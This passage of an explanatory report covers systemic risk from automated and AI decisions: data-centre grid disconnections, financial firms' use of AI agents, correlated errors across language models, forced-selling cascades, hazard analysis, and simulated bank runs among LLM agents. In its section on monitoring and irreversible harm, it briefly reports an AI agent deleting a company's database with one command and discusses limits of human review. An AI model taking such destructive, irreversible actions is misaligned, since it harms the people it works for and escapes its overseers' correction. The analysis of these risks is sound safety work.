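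The Virginia loss of July 2026, about 3,800 MW, was more than twice as large as the bigger of these. But the number of data centres was also growing, so larger losses do not necessarily mean that each data centre had become more likely to disconnect. To calculate that likelihood, researchers would also need to know how many faults data centres stayed connected through, and these counts include only disconnections.

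Texas has had milder problems, which Texas RE, the state's regional reliability organisation, describes as "faint signals" in its *2025 Assessment of Reliability Performance*. At a conference held by NERC (2026), the Texan grid operator, ERCOT, listed its events since 2023. Three of them each involved a single industrial site with electronically controlled motors, so the list is not limited to data centres. It excludes customers who lost power only because the faulty equipment had been supplying them.

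ERCOT's figures include a possible denominator, the 5,728 MW of demand from large customers that had gone through its connection process and were operating. Another 17,181 MW had at least passed its planning studies. If all of that connects too and the same share disconnects after a fault, the loss will be four times as large.

### How much firms hand over to AI

In finance, the possible harm from automated decisions depends on how many decisions firms automate and how many firms share a supplier. The Bank of England ran the survey *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of financial firms. The table combines the 2026 results, from Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), with earlier results from Financial Reporter's *75% of financial services firms using AI*.

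| | 2022 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI | 58% | 75% | 86% |
| AI systems or uses supplied by third parties | 17% | About 33% | 39% |
| Three largest cloud providers' share | Not given | 73% | 79% |
| Three largest model providers' share | Not given | 44% | 54% |

The last two rows show shares of the supplier relationships that firms reported, not of spending or computing power. Third parties supplied 53% of the AI systems that firms considered most important, and only a minority of firms had tested a plan for leaving a supplier. Only 24% said they understood these outside systems well, and 81% relied mainly on the supplier's assurances, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese report based on *Financial Times* coverage. A faulty update from one large supplier could therefore reach many firms that had not checked it themselves.

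Firms have been cautious about giving AI autonomy. In 2024, 55% of AI uses involved some automated decision-making. In 2026, 80% of firms had deployed AI agents, but only 2% had given them broad autonomy. Fewer than 10% were using agents, or planning to use them, to execute trades, start payments or approve outcomes for customers.

Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) bases most of its detailed findings on the 105 firms that completed the full survey, out of 196 that responded. If the 2% refers to those 105 firms, it represents about two of them. The mix of respondents also changed between surveys, which may account for part of the apparent growth.

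The results also depend on what "autonomy" means. An agent that sorts emails without asking may count as autonomous in one survey and not in another. CIO Dive cites a June report by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, in which 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and 93% of those firms gave them autonomy. Neither survey counts decisions, so a firm whose agent handles ten messages a day counts the same as one whose agent handles a million.

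### The Bank of England's assessment

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for risks to the British financial system as a whole, judged in March 2026 that firms had not yet adopted advanced AI in a way that would present systemic risk. According to the Bank's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026), there was little evidence of firms using advanced AI for core decisions, such as whom to lend to or what to trade. A main reason was that firms found it too hard to interpret and predict, so the risks outweighed the gains.

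The committee expected the risks to grow, perhaps rapidly, as the technology improved and firms changed their minds. It also warned that a firm deciding whether to use agents may ignore the harm to others, such as a market more prone to sharp movements. The electric-car owners described at the start had the same incentive, since each saved money without paying for the surge.

The Bank of England was more concerned by November. Its *Financial Stability Report* (2026) says recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control individual agents and the interactions between them, and that shared technologies and suppliers were tying the financial system more closely together. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the committee also considered what might happen when many agents respond to similar information.

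The March judgement is consistent with the survey but covers only advanced AI. A financial system can be exposed to automated cascades without using advanced AI. The program that sold E-minis in 2010 and the software that liquidated crypto positions in 2025 each followed a very simple rule.

### How often language models make the same mistake

If many firms hand decisions to language models, choosing different suppliers may protect them less than they expect from making the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of more than 350 models. In one set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options, two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random choices among the wrong options would have matched a third of the time. Models from the same company made more similar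 errors, but so did more accurate models, even from different companies.

The researchers also had 20 language models rate 60 real CVs against 30 job descriptions. They simulated employers who each chose a model at random and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers decided independently, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview (0.75 to the 20th power). With the language models, about 20% got none.

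The chance level of one third is probably too low, because some wrong answers seem plausible to almost everyone. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) corrects for this by using the other models' mistakes to estimate how plausible each wrong answer is, then measuring how much more often a given pair agrees than those estimates predict. This is a better test of whether two models are unusually alike. But the uncorrected figure matters more for a common shock, because if every bank's model makes the same mistake, the banks act together whatever the reason for it.

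When a task calls for a number instead of a multiple-choice answer, researchers can calculate how strongly the errors correlate, from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for errors that rise and fall in perfect step. If *N* models have an average error correlation of *ρ*, averaging their answers is worth about as much as averaging this many independent ones:

effective number = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*)

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested small models on estimating quantities and found a correlation of 0.591 between the errors of different models. At that correlation, thirty models are equivalent to only about 1.65 independent ones, and even a million would be equivalent to fewer than 1.7.

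The correlation varies widely with the task and the models:

- *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77, against a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for people. Some correlation is unavoidable here, because when an unlikely event happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction.
- *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) used models as judges of other models' answers. The errors of leading models from different companies had a correlation of 0.42, but the correlation between a leading model and an open-weight one (a model that anyone can download) was only 0.07.
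- *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found a correlation of just 0.12 between Claude and Gemini, the two best performers on its 62 tasks. The weaker models averaged 0.90 with one another. With so few tasks, the true figure for Claude and Gemini could be as high as about 0.36.

These results conflict on whether better models are more alike, so a firm cannot assume that models from different suppliers will differ. It would have to test them on its own task. Having the models vote does not necessarily help. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

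All of these studies used test questions or simulated decisions. They show that different models make some of the same mistakes, but not how often those mistakes lead to harmful actions when the models are in use.

### Averages, quiet years and near misses

The average correlation between models' errors can also obscure how often every model fails at once. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) tested 15 leading models on 480 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.46. A standard statistical model based on that average predicts that all 15 would be wrong on about 0.1% of questions. They were all wrong on 16 questions (3.3%), about 30 times as many. The gap remained with only one model from each company. Mistakes in the answer key could produce the same pattern, so each of the 16 questions would need checking by hand. But a firm that used the average to decide how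 many backup models it needed could badly underestimate the risk of all of them failing at once.

A record without disasters is also weak evidence of safety. If banks used autonomous agents for five years and the chance of a systemic failure were 45% each year, there would still be about a 5% chance (0.55^5) that no failure occurred.

Near misses could provide more evidence because they are more common than disasters, but firms have little reason to publicise them. According to Legal 500, the FCA has confirmed that its rules on reporting major incidents will extend to significant AI failures and near misses. These reports can cover only what somebody notices, and Knight Capital's dormant code, for example, caused no near miss that the firm could have reported before the day it ran.

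## Mathematical models and hazard analyses

A mathematical model can calculate what would happen in a simplified market or power grid under conditions that records of past failures don't cover, such as automated traders borrowing twice as much or most firms relying on one supplier's AI. The accuracy of the result depends on the assumptions about how each part reacts. A *hazard analysis* is a structured search, before any accident, for actions that would be unsafe in some circumstances. It needs no estimates of probability, so it suits systems that are too new to have a record.

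### Selling that forces more selling

Suppose an event forces traders to sell shares worth *S* dollars, and every dollar of forced selling lowers prices enough to force another *r* dollars of sales. The second round of selling is then *rS*, the third is *r*²*S*, and so on. If *r* is below 1, each round is smaller than the one before, and together they come to

total forced selling = *S* / (1 − *r*)

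Here *r* is a branching ratio, like the one Dobson estimated for line outages, but counted in dollars.

| *r* | Total selling if *S* is $1 million | Rounds until 90% of it is over |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $2 million | 4 |
| 0.9 | $10 million | 22 |
| 0.99 | $100 million | 230 |

Raising *r* from 0.5 to 0.59 increases the total by about a fifth, but raising it from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the total by ten. A rough estimate of *r*, though good enough when feedback is weak, is therefore nearly useless when it is strong. Strong feedback does leave more time to act. When *r* is 0.99, only about a fifth of the selling has happened after 22 rounds, so a pause then could still prevent most of it.

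If *r* is 1 or more, the rounds do not shrink, and the selling continues until something outside the formula stops it, such as traders running out of shares, buyers returning, or the exchange halting trading.

The size of *r* depends on how much traders have borrowed and how far their sales move the price. Let *A* be the value of the investments that a group of funds holds, and let *L* be their leverage, which is *A* divided by the funds' own money. Let *λ* be the fraction by which the price falls for each dollar sold. If the price falls by a small fraction *x*, the funds lose *xA* of their own money. To bring their leverage back to *L*, they must sell investments worth (*L* − 1)*xA*, which lowers the price by a further *λ*(*L* − 1)*xA*. Dividing this second fall by the first gives

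*r* = *λ*(*L* − 1)*A*

Suppose the funds hold $10 billion of investments and bad news lowers the price by 1%.

| Leverage | Price fall per $1 billion sold | *r* | Total price fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2% | 0.2 | 1.25% |
| 4 | 2% | 0.6 | 2.5% |
| 4 | 3% | 0.9 | 10% |

The funds have borrowed the same amount in the second and third rows, but liquidity is lower in the third, so each sale moves the price 50% further and the total fall is four times as large. An *r* measured on a calm day would be far too low for a moment like the 2010 Flash Crash, when most buyers' orders had disappeared.

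Liquidation software makes *r* even less predictable, because it sells nothing until an account crosses its limit. If many accounts have similar limits, *r* can be zero at one price and above 1 at a slightly lower price.

### Where the power goes when a line fails

The formula for forced selling does not include where each sale takes place. Location matters on a power grid because, when a line is lost, its electricity moves to all the remaining routes at once. More of it takes the routes with lower *reactance* (a line's opposition to alternating current, which increases with length), regardless of how much spare capacity they have.

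Suppose a power station supplies 900 MW to a city over three lines. The northern and middle lines are equally long. The southern line is twice as long, so it carries half as much as each of the others.

| Line | Limit | All lines working | Northern line trips | Middle line trips too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northern | 550 MW | 360 MW | 0 | 0 |
| Middle | 550 MW | 360 MW | 600 MW | 0 |
| Southern | 450 MW | 180 MW | 300 MW | 900 MW |

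After the first trip, the two remaining lines have a combined limit of 1,000 MW, which is more than the city needs. But two thirds of the power flows through the middle line and overloads it. When that line trips, the southern line receives twice its limit and also trips, so the city loses all its power.

The next line to fail may be far from the first. Suppose the northern line has two sections joined end to end. If one section trips, the adjacent section carries no power, and the overload appears on the middle line, which may be many kilometres away. A model in which failures spread only between neighbours, as an infection does, would predict the next failure in the wrong place.

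The result also changes abruptly with demand, so a branching ratio averaged over days when the failure spreads and days when it doesn't would not describe either kind accurately. If the city used 820 MW, the middle line would carry 547 MW after the first trip and stay within its limit. At 830 MW, it would carry 553 MW and trip, and the southern line would then trip too.

This calculation, called a DC power flow, treats voltage as constant, so it could not reproduce the Spanish overvoltage cascade. A model of that cascade would also have to include reactive power and the delays on each plant's relays.

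Some studies of automated grids do not calculate power flows. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) describes scenarios in which AI agents buy and sell electricity on a *smart grid*, where devices exchange data and adjust themselves. The agents herd in one scenario and collude without an agreement in another. Such scenarios suggest why many devices might change their demand at the same time, but an engineer would still have to calculate which power lines this would overload.

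### Payments that wait for one another

A payment system can seize up without triggering any safeguard. Banks make large payments to each other through *real-time gross settlement* systems, which transfer each payment individually and in full. *AI agents for cash management in payment systems* (2025), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, describes the tradeoff in managing a bank's cash in such a system. A bank needs enough cash for its payments to go through promptly, but holding more than it needs is expensive.

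Suppose three banks each hold £20 million and owe £60 million to the next bank in a ring. None can pay first, although each would still have £20 million if all the payments were made. If the first bank borrows £40 million, it can pay the second, which can then pay the third, which can then pay the first. The first bank can then repay the loan, after the three banks have settled £180 million of payments.

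Each bank can save money by programming its software to wait for incoming payments before sending its own. This assumes the other banks will pay first. If every bank's software waits, no payments are sent.

Larger reserves can stop the effects of a missed payment from spreading. If each bank held £60 million and a computer fault prevented the first from paying the second, the second could still pay the third out of its own reserves, but it would then have no cash left for anything else.

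### A failure that every agent shares

Large losses can occur without feedback or a network if all the agents can fail at once. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, studied groups of AI agents built on the same model. Both work for the US Federal Reserve System, though the paper gives only their own views. They measure risk by *expected shortfall*, the average loss over a chosen share of the worst outcomes.

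Suppose each agent has a 0.5% chance per year of a failure that costs $100. If the agents share one model and always fail together, half of the worst 1% of years have a loss of $100 per agent, and the other half have none. The average loss per agent over those worst years is therefore $50, whether there are ten agents or a million.

If the agents fail independently, a bad year for one is usually an ordinary year for the others.

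| Number of agents | Average loss per agent in the worst 1% of years, shared model | The same, independent agents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 |
| 10 | 50 | 11 |
| 100 | 50 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | 50 | 0.7 |

The mean loss per agent is 0.5 a year in every case. With 10,000 independent agents, about 50 fail in a typical year and about 70 in a very bad one. With a shared model, all 10,000 fail together once every 200 years on average, and none fail in the other years.

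Nagaraj and Lee call the figure of 50 a floor because adding agents cannot reduce it. In one of their own simulations, which used different numbers, the floor was about five times the result for independent agents. They also modelled failures that spread from agent to agent. Dividing the agents into separate groups can contain this spread, but it does not lower the floor, because a shared failure affects every group directly.

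Nagaraj and Lee conclude that regulators should limit dependence on any single model before problems occur. How much a second supplier helps depends on how one measures the risk. If the agents are split equally between two suppliers whose models fail independently, each failure is half as large but a failure is almost twice as likely. The second supplier leaves the average over the worst 1% of years at 50, but reduces the average over the worst 0.1% from 100 to about 51. Ten suppliers would reduce the 1% average to 11, the table's figure for ten independent agents.

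Even that is optimistic, because the tests described earlier found that models from different suppliers often make the same mistakes.

### Monitoring and irreversible harm

Nagaraj and Lee also argue that monitoring cannot replace prevention when the harm is irreversible. By prevention they mean making the harmful action impossible, for example by never giving an agent the ability to send money that cannot be recalled. Better repair reduces the damage only when a mistake is reversible, and detecting an irreversible mistake afterwards does not help.

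Their proof also assumes that human review cannot intercept an irreversible action before it takes effect. Suppose agents would cause an irreversible loss with probability *u* each year, and review stops a fraction *c* of such actions in time. The remaining risk is

*u*(1 − *c*)

The assumption sets *c* to zero, so review cannot reduce the risk. If review can stop some of the actions, the conclusion is weaker. Reducing a yearly risk of 0.5% to 0.1% would require review to stop 80% of the actions, which is difficult but possible.

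In one of Nagaraj and Lee's simulations, reviewers block 90% of the harmful actions they examine, and enough review reduces the risk of an irreversible loss to within the chosen limit. Measures that only make repair easier never reduce it that far. The case against relying on repair is therefore much stronger than the case against relying on review.

Whether review can work depends partly on the time between a decision and its effect. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database needed only one command, so nobody had time to step in. Railway's 48-hour delay gives people time to cancel a deletion before it becomes irreversible.

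Review also has limited capacity. If staff can examine 100 actions a day and agents attempt 50 risky ones on a normal day, staff can examine them all and stop 90%. If a faulty update makes thousands of agents attempt 10,000 risky actions on the same day, staff can examine only 1% of them and stop 0.9%, so *c* is close to zero. Nagaraj and Lee's conclusion is therefore most convincing for shared failures, which are their main concern.

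### Expected loss when nothing has failed

A simpler approach multiplies the chance of a failure by its consequences. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, write the expected loss from a decision as

E[Loss] = *P*(*F*) × *P*(*H* | *F*, *A*) × E[*S* | *H*]

*P*(*F*) is the probability that the system fails. *P*(*H* | *F*, *A*) is the probability that a failure leads to harm, given the level of automation *A*. E[*S* | *H*] is the average severity of the harm if it happens. The formula separates two ways a company can reduce risk: making the system fail less often and making a failure easier to stop before it does damage.

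They illustrate it with Knight Capital, which they say lost $440 million. They assume a maximum loss of $500 million and a 90% chance that a failure would lead to harm, and calculate that the probability of failure must have been about 98%. This treats a loss that happened once as the average result of installing software. If every installation had carried a 98% chance of such a failure, the broker would have gone out of business long before 2012. Their estimate that better oversight would have reduced the loss by 83% is no more reliable, because it depends on an assumed 15% chance of harm.

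The formula also counts only harm caused by a failure. For the million car chargers, *P*(*F*) is zero because every charger works, so the expected loss is zero. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, corrects this by counting harm from intended behaviour and from misuse separately. But a calculation for one decision at a time would still miss the surge, because one charger starting at 00:30 does no harm, and adding up a million such results still gives zero.

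Risk also builds up when an agent takes many steps without review. Nagaraj and Lee calculate the chance of at least one harmful action as 1 − (1 − *h*)^*T*, where *h* is the risk at each step and *T* is the number of steps. At 0.4% per step, the chance is 4.7% over 12 steps and 9.2% over 24. This growth is slightly slower than proportional, although they describe it as faster. The risk per step matters more than the number of steps. In their simulation, an attack raises it from 0.4% to 18%, which makes a harmful action 91% likely within 12 steps. A faulty update could have the same effect without an attacker.

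### A market with AI-managed savings

*Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) combined common shocks and feedback in a simulated stock market, where AI agents manage part of the money for individual clients. Each agent gets its opinions of 20 large American companies from one of a few AI models and checks its client's risk every day. Half of the agents sell when prices become more volatile, and 30% of them halve a client's investments after a loss of more than 15%. Their trades move prices, which affect the next day's checks.

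In Kohli's model, the agents' own trading has a 1% chance of pushing the whole market down over five days by more than 0.62% when agents manage 1% of the market, 1.41% when they manage 5%, and 2.16% when they manage 15%. A fifteenfold increase in their share makes the fall about 3.5 times as large. The fall grows more slowly than the share partly because the model assumes, in line with a common finding about markets, that a sale four times as large moves the price only about twice as far.

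The agents caused falls 1.47 to 1.90 times as large as conventional automated advisers did, depending on the share of the market. The conventional advisers had the same opinions but reviewed each client once a month on staggered dates. The comparison is uncertain, since the ratio at a 5% share was 1.82 ± 0.79.

Spreading the agents across ten equal suppliers, instead of having one dominant supplier, changed the worst market-wide falls by only 0.2%, well within the margin of error. The AI models' outputs mostly moved money from one company's shares to another's. The market-wide selling came from the risk rules, which reacted to the same prices whichever model an agent used.

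Concentration mattered when only one supplier's model went wrong. When a false signal made that model too pessimistic, the market fell by 1.05% if 80% of the agents used it and by 0.19% if 10% did. When the same false signal reached every supplier, having more suppliers gave no protection.

A risk rule can also be a common shock, so reducing dependence on a single model, as Nagaraj and Lee advise, may not be enough. Adding a second AI supplier does not help if agents using either model sell at the same level of volatility.

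Changes to the rules and the timing of trades worked much better in Kohli's simulations:

| Change | Effect on the worst five-day falls |
|---|---|
| Spread each trade over 5 days | −24% |
| Spread each trade over 10 days | −36% |
| Give clients different risk limits and settings | −52% |
| Cap the agents' total trading on heavy days | −27% to −59% |
| 5-day trades, different settings and a medium cap together | −63% |

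The strictest cap restricted trading on more than half of all days. When combined with the other changes, the medium cap restricted trading on only 0.7% of days, because those changes had already spread out most of the selling. Kohli found no measurable cost to clients.

Slower trading worked best when agents sold after a loss, but different settings worked best when they sold in response to volatility.

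Part of the benefit from ten-day trades may come from Kohli's use of a five-day period to measure it. Only about half of a ten-day sale can fall within any five-day period, even if the price eventually drops just as far. The evidence for the combined changes is stronger because it includes a measure that does not depend on a five-day period. When Kohli replayed seven historical market declines with agents added, the combined changes reduced the largest fall the agents caused by an average of 62%.

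In the replays, agents managing 10% of the market deepened the 2020 crash by 8.6 percentage points. In the 2008 replay, they sold early and bought again before the market reached its lowest point, which made the overall fall 1.5 points smaller. The danger in this model is therefore greatest in sudden crashes.

Like the car chargers, the agents did most of their damage by acting at the same time, and feedback between them played a small part. Kohli built an index to predict the worst falls, and removing the 1/(1 − *r*) term from it did not make its predictions noticeably worse. In a harsher version of the market, where all agents followed the risk rules and prices moved in full proportion to the size of sales, *r* still reached only 0.06, which adds about 6% to a fall.

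### A model with stronger feedback

Meng and Chen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, estimate a much higher *r* of between 0.15 and 0.35. By the same formula, this would make extreme losses 18% to 54% larger. In their model the feedback comes from predictions that influence the values they are supposed to forecast. AI systems then learn from prices that their own earlier predictions have moved. They define

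*r* = *φρβ* / *λ*

where *φ* is the share of institutions using AI, *ρ* is the similarity of their signals, *β* is the strength of the feedback and *λ* is the effect of trades on prices. Their estimates are 0.70 for *φ*, 0.60 for *ρ* and 0.28 for *β*. These multiply to about 0.12, so an *r* between 0.15 and 0.35 requires a *λ* between about 0.34 and 0.78. The result therefore depends heavily on the price effect as well as on the three estimates.

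The two models disagree about which changes would make markets safer:

| Change | Kohli | Meng and Chen |
|---|---|---|
| More use of AI | Losses grow ever more slowly | Losses grow ever faster |
| More similar AI opinions | Little effect on market-wide falls | Stronger feedback |
| Trades move prices further | Larger losses | Weaker feedback |

The last row is the most puzzling because Meng and Chen put *λ* in the denominator, so their *r* falls when each sale moves the price further. In a cascade of forced selling, *r* rises. They also say that AI reduces market depth because *λ* declines as more institutions use AI, but they define *λ* as the inverse of depth. By that definition, a lower *λ* means a deeper market, in which trades move prices less. This contradiction weakens their conclusion that feedback accelerates as AI spreads.

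Meng and Chen have far more data on real investors, with 99.5 million holdings that 10,957 institutional managers reported to the SEC between 2013 and 2024. Differences in returns among the institutions they classed as AI users were 1.08 times as large during market stress as in calm periods, compared with 1.41 times among the others. This fits their theory that AI users make the same mistakes in both conditions, although the sample contains few crises.

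The holdings reports are quarterly, so they cannot show who sold during a five-day crash. They also do not record which decisions AI made. Meng and Chen inferred the 70% share from how similar portfolios had become, but portfolios can converge for other reasons, such as the growth of index funds.

The models differ in how much of their input comes from the world:

| Model | Measured or estimated | Chosen for illustration |
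|---|---|---|
| Kohli | Share returns from 1990 to 2022, AI suppliers' market shares, similarity of AI models | Share of the market under AI management, number of agents following each risk rule |
| Meng and Chen | Portfolio holdings, and the three estimates drawn from data | The form of the feedback |
| Nagaraj and Lee | None | All numerical values |
| Srivastava and Sah | Knight Capital's loss | Level of automation, maximum loss, effect of oversight |

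Nagaraj and Lee's theorem holds without measured inputs, but calculating the size of the floor accurately requires them. Kohli's results are the most useful for comparing safeguards because each run changed one thing and kept the rest of the market the same. However, Kohli's agents follow fixed rules, whereas language models make the decisions in the experiments in *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (2026).

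### Hazard analysis of a backup-power switch

These calculations cannot include a danger that nobody has thought of. *System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA) is a method for finding such dangers. It treats an accident as a failure to keep a system under control, which can happen even if no part is broken. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) describes the method's four steps, following its handbook. These steps can be applied to the switches that disconnected data centres in northern Virginia.

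The analysts first define the losses to be avoided. The data centre's owner wants to avoid losing power to the computers, and people in the surrounding region want to avoid a blackout. The analysts then work back from these losses to two hazards. A building may run out of backup power, or the grid may lose thousands of megawatts of demand within seconds.

**Step 2 is to draw the control structure**, which shows who can give commands to what and what information comes back. The switch controls the building's connection to the grid, and the only information it receives is the voltage at the building. The owner chooses the switch's settings, such as a limit of three voltage dips in a minute. The utility controls the power line and tries to reconnect it after a short circuit. The drawing has no link between the utility and the switch, so the utility does not know the setting and the switch receives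 no signal that all the dips came from one line.

**Step 3: find the unsafe control actions.** The analysts take each command and ask when it would be dangerous to give it, to withhold it, to give it at the wrong time or to apply it for the wrong length of time. For the command to disconnect from the grid, the answers include these:

| The switch | Danger to the building | Danger to the grid |
|---|---|---|
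| Does not disconnect | Grid supply is failing and the batteries are running down | Demand is too high and operators need it to fall |
| Disconnects | The backup generators do not work | Many other buildings disconnect after the same fault |
| Disconnects at the wrong time | The batteries are already empty | The fault is about to clear |
| Stays disconnected for the wrong time | The generators run out of fuel | Many buildings return at the same moment |

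**Step 4 is to explain how each unsafe action could happen.** In one *loss scenario*, based on the 2024 event in northern Virginia, repeated attempts to reconnect a single line set off the dip counters in many buildings at once, even though every switch and relay works as designed. Other scenarios involve ordinary faults, such as a jammed switch.

The analysts can then write a requirement, for example that a single line fault must not make many buildings disconnect at once. No switch can meet this requirement alone, because the switches receive no information about what the others are doing. The owners would have to coordinate their settings, or the utility would have to send them a signal.

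This analysis is easy to write now that the disconnections have happened. In 2023, a data-centre owner might have listed only their own losses in the first step, which would have left the right-hand column of the table empty. The method works systematically from the losses people list, but they have to decide for themselves whose losses to include.

### Hazard analysis for AI and welfare decisions

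According to *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), engineers developed the theory behind STPA partly because probabilities are so hard to model accurately. The paper describes STPA's usefulness for AI, compared with its usefulness elsewhere, as an open question. It also reports that people who work on AI struggle to connect controls on individual components with hazards in the whole system. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) adapted STPA's four steps into a guideline for AI, so that analysts can examine the people and organisations around a model as well as the model itself.

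de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026), in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, used STPA on Avola, a program that helps officials in a Dutch city decide who qualifies for welfare benefits. Avola applies rules taken from the law, and a caseworker makes the final decision. The city describes the program in a public register of its algorithms. The researchers asked eight people, from the city administration, civil society groups and the offices of municipal ombudsmen, to map how the program fits into the wider system.

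Their maps revealed hazards that the register alone would not have shown. People might wrongly lose benefits, the system's performance might deteriorate, and claimants might be unable to contest a wrong decision. A similar map of Robodebt would have needed a link from the tribunals' rulings against income averaging to the officials who could change the calculation.

The Dutch study did not include claimants or the program's developers, so its maps may still have gaps. It also does not estimate how often any of the hazards occur, so a city cannot work out from its long list alone which one to deal with first.

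Quantifying a loss scenario often requires information that nobody has collected. For the backup-power switches, a planner would need to know how many megawatts of demand depend on switches with similar settings. Dominion's preliminary findings on the July 2026 event did not establish that figure.

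## Simulations and experiments with automated agents

The agents in Kohli's simulated market sold because a fixed rule required them to. To find out what less predictable software would do, researchers put language models and learning algorithms into simulated banks, funds and markets and record their choices. The researchers still decide what each agent knows and how much it can gain or lose.

### Fifteen depositors and one bank

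*Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* introduces FRAIL, a set of three simulated financial settings, and uses it to test seven language models, including Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4.1 and two versions of GPT-5.6. In each run, copies of a single model played every role.

In the first setting, fifteen depositors have 15 units of money in a bank and decide in each of twelve rounds whether to withdraw. The bank starts with 1.125 units of cash and 15.075 units of long-term assets. Each unit of assets is worth 1.131 if the bank holds it to the end, but 0.85 if the bank has to sell it early. A depositor gets 1 per unit by withdrawing, or 1.114 by staying until the end. The bank fails if it cannot pay a withdrawal, or if its cash and the final value of its assets come to less than it owes the remaining depositors.

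Suppose each depositor has one unit and three withdraw in the first round. The bank pays out all its cash, then sells 2.21 units of assets to raise the other 1.875. The table shows what happens if three more withdraw in each of the next two rounds.

| Total withdrawn | Final value of cash and assets | Owed to remaining depositors | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18.175 | 16.710 | 1.465 |
| 3 | 14.555 | 13.368 | 1.187 |
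| 6 | 10.563 | 10.026 | 0.537 |
| 9 | 6.571 | 6.684 | −0.113 |

The bank fails after the third round. It sells its remaining assets early, and the six depositors who stayed get about 0.82 each. They would have had 1.114 if everyone had stayed, and 1 if they had withdrawn in time. With these payoffs, staying makes sense only for a depositor who thinks the bank is more than about 61% likely to survive.

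In each round, each model gave a probability of withdrawing, and the simulation used it to draw the action at random. Small probabilities add up over twelve rounds. If every depositor gave 7% each time, about 8.7 of the 15 would withdraw on average, which is roughly the number that makes the bank fail. The models had no information about the number of rounds, so they could not have calculated this. Their instructions also included a reminder that heavy withdrawals may indicate elevated risk.

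In the second setting, eight creditors decide whether to renew their loans to a borrower whose assets pay out later. In the third, a crowdfunded project can start only if fourteen of fifteen possible backers pledge money. In the basic version of each setting, participants cannot communicate. The researchers then tried three kinds of commitment. The bank, borrower or project founder could pay participants to promise to stay, or ask for the promise without paying. Alternatively, participants could form a coalition whose members could not withdraw while they belonged to it.

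| Failure rate | No commitments | Paid promises | Unpaid promises | Coalitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank run | 77% | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Debt renewal | 83% | 49% | 37% | 43% |
| Crowdfunding | 23% | 3% | 14% | 14% |

Crowdfunding failed less often because hesitating did less damage. Backers could get their money back, whereas every withdrawal weakened the bank. Most debt failures (26 of 29) came before the borrower's first assets had paid out.

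Each percentage covers 35 runs, five for each of seven models, and the models differed greatly. Without commitments, four models lost the bank every time, while DeepSeek saved it every time. But DeepSeek failed in all five debt runs, so success in one setting did not predict success in another. With so few runs per model, one that failed all five could have a true failure rate anywhere from 57% to 100%.

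Coalitions worked partly because members could not withdraw. If seven of the fifteen depositors join and stay, the other eight cannot make the bank fail. More informatively, most models chose to join, and depositors outside the coalition also became less likely to withdraw. However, coalitions hardly helped the two GPT-5.6 models, which accounted for all nine remaining bank failures.

The researchers chose settings in which the bank could either survive or fail, so 77% is not an estimate for real banks. They also tested four of the models with a stronger bank, which had more cash and better returns and, by the same calculation, could survive eleven withdrawals instead of eight. It still failed in 17 of 20 runs.

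### Learning to avoid a sound fund

A run on an investment fund works in much the same way, because the fund has to sell assets at a loss to pay investors who leave. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, in *Ex Machina*, simulated a fund with 50 investors, of whom 30 could leave early. Those who left received 1. If *W* investors left, each of those who stayed received on average

2*θ* × (50 − 1.25*W*) / (50 − *W*)

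where *θ* is the strength of the fund's investments, from 0.4 to 1 in the experiment.

| Strength *θ* | Payoff from staying if nobody else leaves | If the other 29 leave | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.59 | Leave |
| 0.60 | 1.20 | 0.79 | Depends on the others |
| 0.80 | 1.60 | 1.05 | Stay |

The researchers first filled the fund with simple programs that learned by a method called *Q-learning*. Each program continually updates its estimates of the value of leaving and of staying at each level of strength. It usually picks the option with the higher estimate, but sometimes picks at random to gain experience. The programs trained for 500,000 episodes, and the researchers repeated the training 25 times.

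When the fund always paid the amount in the formula, the programs learned to leave funds with a strength below about 0.56 and stay in stronger ones. The researchers then added a risk of default. A fund of strength 0.8 now had an 80% chance of paying out and otherwise paid nothing, with the payout raised to keep the average at 1.60. The programs now all left funds with a strength of up to about 0.85, even though the change should make no difference to an investor who cares only about the average. Above 0.77, staying was better whatever the others did.

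The way the programs update their estimates explains this. After each episode,

new estimate = 0.9 × old estimate + 0.1 × latest payoff

Suppose a program correctly estimates that staying is worth 1.60. After one default the estimate falls to 1.44, and after five in a row it is 0.94. Leaving always pays 1, so the program now leaves. The chance of five defaults in a row is about 1 in 3,000, but each program encounters a fund of this strength roughly 20,000 times.

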